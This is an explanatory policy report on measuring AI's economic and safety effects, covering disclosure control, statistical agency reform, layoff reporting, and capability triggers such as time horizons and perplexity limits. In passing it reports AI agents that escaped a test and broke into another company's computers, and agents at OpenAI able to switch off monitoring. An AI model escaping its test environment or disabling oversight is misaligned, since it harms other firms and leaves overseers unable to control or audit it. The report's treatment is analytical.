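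The act contains two possible answers. First, it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is plainly operating outside the laboratory. The second answer is weaker, because the act defines real-world testing as gathering data on a system's intended use, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

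Only a court could settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can demand records on a model once it is on sale, but not records from the stage when the agents escaped. California's reporting law had much the same gap in July.

### Publishing totals without exposing anyone

A public body that obtains company records still has to publish figures without revealing facts about any one person or firm. Statisticians call the methods for doing so "disclosure control".

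Companies can have a language model summarise each chatbot conversation without names or other personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the company releases a group only if its summaries come from enough different people. With a minimum of 50, for example, "drafting a letter to a landlord" would probably appear in the results, but a request that only three people made would not. The minimum has to count people rather than conversations, because one person could have the same conversation 50 times. The minimum also hides rare events, which may include the harms officials most want to know about.

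Totals for companies are harder to protect. Suppose three firms sell 75, 20 and 5 units of computing power, and an agency publishes only the total of 100. Each firm can subtract its own sales to find out how much the other two sold combined.

| Firm | Own sales | Total minus own sales | What it learns about its largest rival | Rival's true sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 25 | The second firm sold at most 25 | 20 |
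| Second | 20 | 80 | The first firm sold at most 80 | 75 |
| Third | 5 | 95 | The first firm sold at most 95 | 75 |

The second firm's upper limit of 80 for the first firm's sales is less than 7 percent above the true figure. If the second firm also knows that the third is tiny, it can guess the first firm's sales almost exactly.

A common safeguard is to add up the sales of all firms except the two largest and divide the result by the sales of the largest. Here that is 5 divided by 75, or 6.7 percent. An agency that required at least 10 percent would suppress the total (leave it out). If the three firms had sold 50, 30 and 20, the ratio would be 20 divided by 50, or 40 percent, and the agency could publish the total.

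Withholding one figure is often not enough to keep it secret. If an agency withheld the total for California but published those for the country and the other 49 states, anyone could work out the missing number by subtraction. The agency would have to withhold at least one more state's total. In an industry with a handful of large suppliers, these rules could remove most of the detailed figures. The agency could instead publish a range, merge several regions or ask the largest firm for permission to publish. Agency officials would still have the exact numbers.

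Another method is to add a small random number, or noise, to each figure. Suppose an agency reports that 41 people in a town used a chatbot for medical questions in May and 40 did in June. A neighbour who knows that only one person moved away, and that nobody else changed their habits, can work out that this person had asked a chatbot medical questions. If the agency had added noise to both figures, the neighbour could not be sure whether the drop came from the person leaving or from the noise.

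In one standard version, differential privacy, the typical size of the noise is s/ε, where s is the most that one person's data can change the figure and ε is a number the agency chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. For a count of people, s is 1, so if ε is 0.5, the typical size is 2, and the noise stays within about 6 in either direction 95 percent of the time. That hardly matters for a count of 10,000, but it could turn a count of 12 into anything from 6 to 18.

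Adding noise works badly for the three firms. To hide the first firm completely, the agency would have to set s to at least 75. With the same ε, the noise would often exceed the total of 100, so the published figure would be worthless. Adding noise therefore works much better for statistics about millions of users than for those about a few suppliers.

The National Academies also mention secure multiparty computation, which lets companies add up their figures without showing them to anyone. The first firm splits its sales of 75 into three random pieces, such as 40, 60 and −25. The second splits its 20 into −10, 15 and 15, and the third splits its 5 into 30, −50 and 25. Each firm keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others. The firms then add up the pieces they hold and publish the results, which are 60, 25 and 15. These add up to the firms' total sales of 100, although no firm has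 seen another's sales. This could reassure companies that don't trust the agency with their records. But the second firm can still subtract its 20 from the total and learn that the other two sold 80 between them, and the agency can't check whether a firm started with its true figure.

### What companies object to

AI companies most often object that their records contain trade secrets. Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and it gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's November report. This is a good reason not to publish a developer's training methods, but a weaker reason to keep them from officials who face penalties for leaking, as American railway examiners did after 1906. Many figures also lose their commercial value with time, so an agency could publish last year's computing use even if it could not publish last month's.

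Users' privacy is a more serious concern, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell an official. A government with access to raw conversations could use them for policing. But most of the indicators don't require anyone outside the company to read a conversation. An agency can ask for counts by task and region and set the minimum group size itself. It would still need some way to check the counts, such as sending inspectors to the company to rerun its software.

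Companies also warn that disclosure could help attackers. A detailed account of how a model got round its safeguards might teach someone else to do it, and an agency that stored such accounts from every developer would be an obvious target for hackers. Evaluators who work inside the company reduce this risk because they can leave the most sensitive records there. Publishing their findings could still help attackers, so it is often reasonable to wait until the company has fixed the flaw. The delay should have a fixed limit, or a company could postpone a report indefinitely by not fixing the flaw.

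Cost is a less convincing objection for the largest companies, which already meter how much their models process. Sorting that use by industry would be new work that small developers might find expensive, but a size threshold could exempt them.

The complaint about overlapping rules is stronger. If an incident met every definition, a developer might have to report it separately to New York, California and the EU, each with its own deadline, which would add work without providing new information. Governments could agree on a common form and let each authority add the few questions its own law requires. They could also agree on a common form for embedded evaluators. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make it easier to compare its access with that of other evaluators who use the standard.

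### How far the factory comparison holds

Some of these objections resemble the mill owners' complaints that fencing overhead shafts would be expensive and could cause fires. The factory inspectors answered the claim about cost with figures from mills that had already fenced their shafts. Officials could test AI companies' estimates the same way, by asking a few companies to complete one quarterly return and recording how long it took.

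The warning about fire was also a claim that a safety measure would create a new danger. AI companies have a better case for making that claim, because people anywhere in the world can exploit a published weakness. The dispute over shafts had no real counterpart to users' privacy, because the machines held no private information about customers.

Large mill owners sometimes supported inspection because it would restrain their competitors, and AI companies may have similar motives. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit evaluators, he called for every leading AI company to do the same. A company that already pays for careful monitoring is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must pay for it too. As with the mills, this self-interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

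Victorian inspectors could question workers in private, a right that today's evaluators lack. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can ask to add names to the list, but OpenAI will then know whom Apollo wants to talk to. An employee with something damaging to report therefore has good reason to stay silent.

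AI inspectors would have far fewer places to visit than Victorian factory inspectors, one of whom had 2,000 factories in his district. A small team could spend months at each of the leading AI developers.

The comparison fails mainly because AI use is harder to see from outside. An inspector could see a mill's lights from the road at night. A data centre's electricity consumption shows roughly how hard its computers are working, but not whether they are answering customers, training a new model or running agents that have escaped a test. Even a victim may not know whose AI was responsible, as Hugging Face found in July.

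Inspectors of AI would therefore depend on the company's records much more than Horner did. He could check a mill's register by looking at the children, but an official who doubts an AI company's logs may have nothing else to check them against. The company's AI agents may also be able to switch off its monitoring, as some at OpenAI could. A right to see the logs would be much more useful if the law also required companies to store them where neither their staff nor their models could alter them.

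## What would official statistical agencies have to change?

American statistical agencies could learn much more about AI and jobs by adding a few questions and occupation codes to surveys and records they already use. Most of the proposed changes are technically modest. The harder problem is that the agencies have lost staff and money, and fewer people answer their surveys.

### Adding questions and linking records

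The simplest proposal is for the Census Bureau to ask about AI in its Annual Business Survey every year instead of every few years. Goldschlag proposes asking at least whether a firm uses AI and how this affects its demand for workers and skills. The bureau has already tested questions on both, so the main burden would be the time firms spend filling in the form. Researchers could then follow AI use from year to year in a very large sample, but the results would still be late. If a 2027 edition asked about 2026 and kept to the pace of the 2023 edition, its results would come out in autumn 2028. Goldschlag also proposes running the detailed AI supplement to the faster BTOS every year, which would provide some of the information sooner.

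A more ambitious proposal concerns the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. Nearly all American employers send their state a quarterly list of their workers and each worker's earnings, which the state uses to run unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau gets these lists through agreements with the states and uses them to publish the indicators, which cover employment, earnings, hires and departures by industry, place and type of worker. But most states don't ask for workers' occupations.

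Suppose an insurer with 1,000 staff loses 50 claims clerks over a year and hires 50 software engineers. The indicators would show 50 departures, 50 hires and no change in employment. With occupation codes, they would also show one occupation shrinking and another growing. Because they draw on millions of records, they could show these changes even for small occupations.

The bureau could get occupation codes from tax returns, on which people write their occupation. Goldschlag notes that Bryant and colleagues have made significant progress in turning these entries into codes. The bureau could then match the codes to each person's wage records, with no extra work for employers. But it would need permission to use the tax data and time to check the matches. People also describe their jobs loosely and file only once a year, so a clerk who became an engineer in June might appear under one occupation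 for the whole year.

The other source is employers. Washington State already requires them to report occupation codes with their wage records. These records should show when people change jobs more precisely than tax returns do, but employers have to match their own job titles to the official codes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) suggests that language models could help. Because states run the wage-record system, the federal government would have to pass a law, pay states to modernise their systems, or offer a standard for them to adopt voluntarily. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards.

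Either way, the indicators come out about three quarters after the period they describe, so a fall in hiring between January and March would show up around December. Goldschlag proposes shortening the wait by adding data from the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report new hires to their state within 20 days, and states forward the records at least twice a month.

He would also link the wage records to firms' survey answers about AI. Researchers could then compare hiring in firms that use AI with hiring in firms that don't, without asking more survey questions. The comparison alone would not show what AI caused.

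The third main proposal is to add AI questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks businesses each month for their total openings, hires, quits and layoffs. Goldschlag would ask whether the business uses AI and perhaps how many hires and departures resulted from it. The BTOS shows only whether AI raised or lowered a firm's employment, but JOLTS could count those hires and departures almost in real time.

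But only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete JOLTS each month. Suppose 7,500 reply, and the number that report laying someone off because of AI rises from 75 one month to 90 the next. If the two months were separate random samples, the margin of error on that change would be about 25, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Nine senators suggested that JOLTS also collect the occupations and wages of people who join or leave each business. Goldschlag and the Foundation for American Innovation both think it would be better to record occupations in wage records. Under the senators' proposal, employers would have to look up details of individual workers, whereas JOLTS now collects only totals, and more employers might stop replying. A yes-or-no question about AI use would be much less work for them.

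Household surveys could also ask workers about AI. The foundation proposes adding three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey, on whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Because the same survey records jobs and hours, researchers could compare users with non-users directly. The foundation also wants AI questions in a new National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which will follow the same young people for decades. Interviews begin in 2027, and BLS is already testing the questionnaire. If the first round leaves out AI, researchers will have no baseline for that group.

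### Asking employers whether AI caused a layoff

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and some states have their own versions. In 2025, New York began asking employers whether AI was a reason for the layoffs. No notice filed there in the following year cited AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

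Employers are more forthcoming elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21 percent of all the cuts it counted, and more than double the 54,694 attributed to AI a year earlier.

The two counts cover different places and different events, but it is hard to reconcile New York's zero with Challenger's fifth. Incentives probably explain much of the difference. A company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales when it talks to investors, but citing AI on an official notice gains it little and may anger its workers or attract regulators. Challenger's figure may therefore be too high and New York's too low. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

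PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* describes a Senate bill of the same name that would require notices of mass layoffs to say when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the percentage of lost jobs it accounted for. Even an honest employer may not have a single right answer. Suppose a company with 100 staff loses a fifth of its sales and installs software that cuts the labour needed for each sale by a quarter. It now needs 60 people. AI accounts for 20 of the 40 lost jobs if the fall in sales is counted first, but 25 if the software is counted first.

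| Order of calculation | Jobs lost to weak sales | Jobs lost to AI | AI's share of the 40 lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales first | 20 | 20 | 50 percent |
| AI first | 15 | 25 | 62.5 percent |

The bill would give the Labor Department 300 days to issue guidance that could specify which order employers should use. But officials would still have to trust employers' estimates of how much labour the software saved. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

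Layoff notices also miss jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring, which accounts for most of the decline among young workers in the payroll study. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would cover some of these losses. According to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*, listed companies, some private companies and federal agencies would report job losses and changes in hiring each quarter, and the Labor Department would publish a summary. These reports would cover more than layoff notices do, but they would still rely on employers' own explanations.

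A confidential survey might get franker answers, because nobody outside the agency could connect them with a company. Officials could also use it to check layoff notices. If many firms in a state told BLS privately that AI had led to layoffs, but almost none said so in their notices, officials would know not to use the notices to count AI-related layoffs.

### What is law and what is only proposed

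Congress has told BLS to measure AI's effects on jobs, but most of the specific changes are still proposals.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Calls on agencies to study AI's effect on jobs and plans a research hub in the Labor Department | Administration policy |
| Directive with the 2026 federal budget | Tells BLS to track job loss, creation and displacement | Adopted |
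| Nine senators' letter, spring 2026 | Asks for better data from three surveys | A request |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Would require the hub, new statistics and AI disclosure in layoff notices | Introduced December 2025, in committee in July 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Warner and Hawley) | Would require quarterly reports from employers | Introduced November 2025, with a House version in June 2026 |
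| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Would block state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| State layoff notices | Ask employers about AI's role | In force in New York and Connecticut, due in California in July 2027 |

The budget directive gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) a task but doesn't specify a method. The exposure categories BLS published in August 2026 don't measure how many jobs were lost or created. The senators' letter names particular surveys, but it can't compel an agency to change them.

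The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, the most detailed of the bills, would have the Census Bureau test a regular data series on how workers move between at least 15 occupations. The series could show whether displaced clerks find similar work, move into growing occupations or take jobs that pay less. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the bill in July, witnesses supported better data and one called for common definitions, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

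The bill provides little money for this kind of expertise. It would let the Labor Department employ up to 20 AI and data specialists at a time but authorises only $6 million for them. That is $75,000 a year for each post if all 20 are filled throughout the four years in which the department could make appointments. The research hub would get no new money. The department could pay for it from existing budgets, including that of BLS, so the hub might compete for funds with the surveys it needs.

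The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is further from becoming law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft on June 4 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes how the draft would block state laws. The draft would reportedly also require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, but Tech Jacks Solutions could not confirm this from the text.

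States have moved faster. California's law will require quarterly public summaries of jobs lost to technology, as well as the notices themselves. In August 2026, New York legislators were urging the governor to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). If states define AI-related job losses differently, nobody will be able to add up their totals.

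The European Union has gone further in making AI a routine subject of official surveys. Eurostat coordinates a yearly survey of firms' technology use, and national offices ask broadly the same questions, so adoption rates are comparable across countries. The survey provides little information about jobs, however. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks firms about AI in a frequent, voluntary business survey. Like the BTOS, it produces results quickly, but they depend on which firms choose to answer.

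### Fewer staff and fewer replies

New questions are of little use if too few people answer them or the agency can't process the results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget rose from $698 million in 2024 to $704 million in 2025, but the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) calculates that inflation more than cancelled the increase. The bureau's purchasing power was 14.2 percent lower than in 2009. The president asked Congress for $648 million for 2026.

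The bureau has also lost an estimated 22 percent of its staff since 2024, which would leave about 1,600 people if it started from the 2,058 positions it had that year. In late 2025, 13 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant, including three of the five in the office responsible for employment and unemployment. Across the federal statistical system, the cuts hit modernisation and IT hardest, according to a report described in Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025). Linking wage records to tax returns and surveys is modernisation and IT work.

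Several of the cuts directly affect the AI proposals. BLS slowed its redesign of the Current Population Survey, which would include the new questions for workers. It also suspended outside researchers' access to its confidential data in a network of secure research centres. Goldschlag wants the government to fund more AI research in these centres, because detailed records give researchers a better chance of separating AI's effects from those of other causes.

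Falling response rates are an older problem. A June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that response rates had declined steadily for a decade in the surveys behind the monthly jobs report, according to a summary by Legis1. In October 2023, Britain's statistical office suspended the usual estimates from its main labour survey because too few households had replied. An AI supplement would have helped little when the office could not publish a reliable unemployment rate.

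Politics can also interrupt data collection. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 prevented BLS from collecting the household data for October, so the United States had no official unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in the survey's history.

### The dismissal of the commissioner

On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in the second year of her four-year term. The bureau had just reported weak job growth for July and large downward revisions for the previous two months. Trump accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the report.

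Revisions are a normal result of publishing early. Suppose BLS asks 1,000 employers how many jobs they added, and the 600 that reply on time added one each. The bureau estimates that all 1,000 employers together added 1,000 jobs. If the other 400 reply a month later that they each lost one, the correct total is 600 minus 400, or 200. The estimate falls by 800 even though every employer reported honestly and the bureau made no arithmetic error.

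Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had joined BLS in 2015, by 51 to 47 on August 7, 2026. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

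That report is good evidence that staff were still willing to publish unwelcome figures. Mutikani found no evidence of manipulation, and BLS had reported job losses in several months. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any changes to methods and that BLS would announce the changes in advance, with the supporting research.

Future commissioners may still remember McEntarfer's firing. The administration also plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work it classes as influencing policy. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, fears that this will include statisticians, who don't set policy, though their figures affect it. An official who could be fired over an unwelcome number might delay a new data series on AI or choose a safer survey question, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a falsified figure.

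### Who should do the work?

Federal agencies have a register of nearly all employers, access to administrative records, and laws that protect respondents' answers, all of which would be hard to replace. But they are slow, and the government that funds them may dislike the results.

Universities with donor funding can start a survey much faster than agencies can, and they can try out questions that agencies might later adopt. But they can't require anyone to answer, their samples are usually small, and a survey series may end when its grant runs out. Those that use company records, as Stanford does with ADP's payroll data, also depend on the company's continued cooperation.

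AI companies have the most detailed usage records, but each has data only on its own customers and can stop publishing it at any time. Google has endorsed the PREPARE Act, which would encourage companies to share anonymised data voluntarily. That support is useful, but it doesn't show that Google would accept a legal duty to provide the same data.

A new body could be more independent of the Labor Department, whose secretary publicly criticised BLS's estimates after McEntarfer's dismissal. Britain's statistical office, a partial model, belongs to the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. This makes it harder for ministers to interfere, but it did not prevent the collapse in survey responses.

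A new American body would need its own legal powers and confidentiality rules, or permission to use the agencies' records. Congress would still control its budget. If the new body had to ask the Census Bureau for every wage record, it might add a layer of approval without producing figures any sooner. An independent board that reviewed the agencies' methods and published its findings would be easier to create, though the administration disbanded several existing advisory committees in 2025.

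The administration's 2026 budget request proposed bringing BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis together in the Commerce Department. This could make it easier to link BLS's surveys with the Census Bureau's wage records, but it could also let one political appointee put pressure on all three agencies.

Agencies should probably produce the permanent series, while private sources provide earlier estimates. Suppose a payroll company's records show that jobs in an occupation fell by 10 percent in a year, and official wage records later show a fall of 6 percent. Analysts could correct the earlier estimate and treat the company's next figure with more caution. If the company stopped publishing, the official series would continue. Agencies that rely on private data could also require notice before a series ends and keep a copy of the past records.

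### What Wright's bureau suggests about trust

Carroll Wright won employers' trust by staying out of party politics, letting readers check his sums and, in Washington, promising confidentiality. Matsumoto's promise to publish the research behind any change in methods serves a similar purpose. Groshen welcomed Matsumoto's appointment partly because he had no history of political publications, much as Wright's lack of ties to the labour movement had helped him.

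But Wright mainly needed the trust of the businesses he was studying, whereas the attack on BLS came from the president. Sound methods and a fixed term did not protect McEntarfer. Wright's personal approach to employers would also do little to raise response rates today. He could send agents to interview a few hundred families for a study, but a monthly national survey needs tens of thousands of replies.

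Wright also avoided some disputes by not asking the questions that caused them. BLS can't do that with AI, because Congress has told it to track job losses. Wright's agents read employers' pay books, and BLS can similarly use employers' existing records to collect data on occupations and wages. But there may be no record of why a company decided not to hire someone.

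## When should an indicator trigger action, and what happens once it does?

A trigger is a rule fixed in advance that starts an action when an indicator passes a set value. With a trigger, officials don't have to argue about what a figure means after they have seen it, but they still have to choose which figure to use. Tests of what AI models can do give the earliest signals, because researchers can run them before a model goes on sale. Employment figures and records of harm come later, once people are using the model, but they measure the effects governments want to prevent.

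### From what models can do to who loses work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is an early signal that has moved very quickly. It tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the original brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as readily as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent in November 2026.

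That doesn't mean 41 percent of freelancers are about to lose their work. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score would not cover all remote work. Clients also can't tell in advance which projects the AI will get right, so they have to check all of them. Suppose a client has ten projects that would cost $200 each from a professional, and an AI attempts them all for almost nothing and gets four right. If checking costs $50 per project and a professional redoes the other six, the client pays $1,700 instead of $2,000, a saving of 15 percent. If checking costs $90 per project, the client pays $2,100, which is $100 more than hiring professionals for all ten.

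METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026, though the later figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

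Much paid work lacks the checkable answers that these tasks have. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of time horizons with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A trigger based on benchmarks could therefore go off long before models can do the same work inside a company.

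The horizons are also imprecise. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had passed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift the date a model passed a limit by about four months.

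The doubling time is more reliable, since it moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the same analysis. But a steady doubling time doesn't prove steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 of the tasks and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

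Any single test eventually becomes too easy to be useful. The best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to about 90 percent in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores could hardly go higher, and companies stopped reporting them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one score, so harder tests can take over from easier ones. The best score on the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

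### Two triggers for unemployment

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically at the start of a recession. Her rule uses the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, ū, and compares it with the lowest such average in the previous twelve months:

Sₜ = ūₜ − min(ūₜ₋₁, …, ūₜ₋₁₂)

The payments begin when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous year. If unemployment was 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6 percent in the last three months, the average is 4.4 percent. If the lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.8 percent, the difference is 0.6 points and the payments begin.

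Averaging reduces the noise in the household survey but delays the signal. If unemployment jumped from a steady 4 percent to 5 and stayed there, the three-month average would rise only to 4.33 in the first month, and the rule would not respond until the second. Averaging also requires complete data. The rate for October 2025 is missing, so three successive averages lacked a month.

The Sahm rule would have signalled every American recession since 1970 soon after it began. In July 2024 it signalled a recession, but the economy kept growing. The signal was wrong partly because unemployment had risen as more people looked for work, rather than because employers were cutting jobs.

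Congress never adopted Sahm's payments, but it has long used a trigger for extended unemployment benefits. Under the standard rule, a state pays up to 13 extra weeks when the share of insured workers claiming benefits, averaged over 13 weeks, is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. Nobody has to vote, and the extra benefits end when the state no longer meets these conditions.

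The comparison with earlier years can end the benefits too soon. Suppose the share is 3 percent for two years, then rises to 5.5 percent and stays there. It is 183 percent of the average of the previous two years in the first bad year, 129 percent in the second, and 100 percent in the third. The extra benefits therefore stop in the third year, even though just as many people are claiming. If AI permanently reduced demand for some kinds of work, the higher share would become the baseline for this type of trigger after two years.

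A national trigger could also miss the loss. If one in ten of the exposed young workers in the payroll study became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points, too little to set off Sahm's rule. A trigger for AI would have to follow particular occupations or age groups. Warner and Hawley's bill would require quarterly figures on job losses, but it sets no level at which help for workers would begin.

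### Why most alarms could be false

When an event is rare, an indicator can be right in most months even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose a sudden loss of jobs begins in 2 percent of months, and an indicator catches 90 percent of these shocks but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of ordinary months. Over 10,000 months, it would catch 180 of the 200 shocks and raise 490 false alarms in the 9,800 ordinary months. Only 27 percent of its 670 alarms would be correct.

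The share of alarms that are real is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of months in which a shock begins, s is the share of shocks the indicator catches, and f is the share of ordinary months in which it gives a false alarm. The table shows what happens if officials add another indicator with the same error rates.

| Rule for acting | Shocks caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
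|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator sounds | 180 | 490 | 27 percent |
| Both sound, with independent errors | 162 | About 25 | 87 percent |
| Both sound, with linked false alarms | 162 | 245 | 40 percent |
| Either sounds | 198 | About 956 | 17 percent |

Requiring both indicators removes almost all the false alarms if their errors are independent, but it also misses 18 more shocks. Two indicators that both depend on office hiring could react to the same rise in interest rates. The row for linked false alarms shows that most alarms are false again if, when one indicator sounds in an ordinary month, the other does too half the time. A payroll series and a count of benefit claims would probably be more independent than two payroll series, though a recession would still affect both.

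Waiting for the slower indicator also delays help, because official figures from wage records come out months after those from payroll companies. If an occupation were losing 10,000 jobs a month, it would lose another 80,000 during an eight-month wait for confirmation.

A government can avoid some of this cost by acting in two steps. When one indicator signals a shock, the government could do something cheap, such as interviewing employers or preparing retraining places, and hold back the larger payments until a second indicator does too. In the example, a single indicator gives about 2.7 false alarms for every real one, so the cheap step is worthwhile if its net benefit in a real shock is more than 2.7 times its cost in a false alarm.

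The real error rates of an AI trigger are unknown. Sahm could test her rule on past recessions, but there is no agreed list of past AI shocks. Officials could at least estimate how often a trigger would give a false alarm by running it on payroll records from before chatbots existed, since any alarm in those years would have had another cause.

### Triggers for limits on AI

Limits on AI development have to rely on early signals, because a model is already in use by the time it affects employment or causes recorded harm. Some developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would require safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

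Anthropic's framework also has a numerical threshold, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its study of the company, read METR's report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

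METR's own estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic would have passed the threshold some time ago if a serious possibility were enough, but would not have met it if near certainty were required, because much of the range is below 2. A usable trigger must specify how much certainty it requires and who decides. Otherwise a company with a commercial interest in continuing can choose the interpretation that suits it.

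Whether a threshold is reached also depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when, according to Epoch AI, progress was already much faster than before. The current pace could look nearly four times as fast as that of the two years before March 2024. Anthropic's wording refers to the fastest sustained period, so nobody can make the threshold easier to reach by choosing a slow baseline.

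In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading AI labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the measure. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal cannot serve as a trigger for action until someone fills in those details.

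### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens, then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Its loss would be 1.39. If it improved to one in two, its perplexity would be 2 and its loss 0.69.

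Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for this measure because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's scores. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that these scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The scores are losses, not perplexities, since perplexity can't go below 1.

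Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses what the model gains from later reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

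| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

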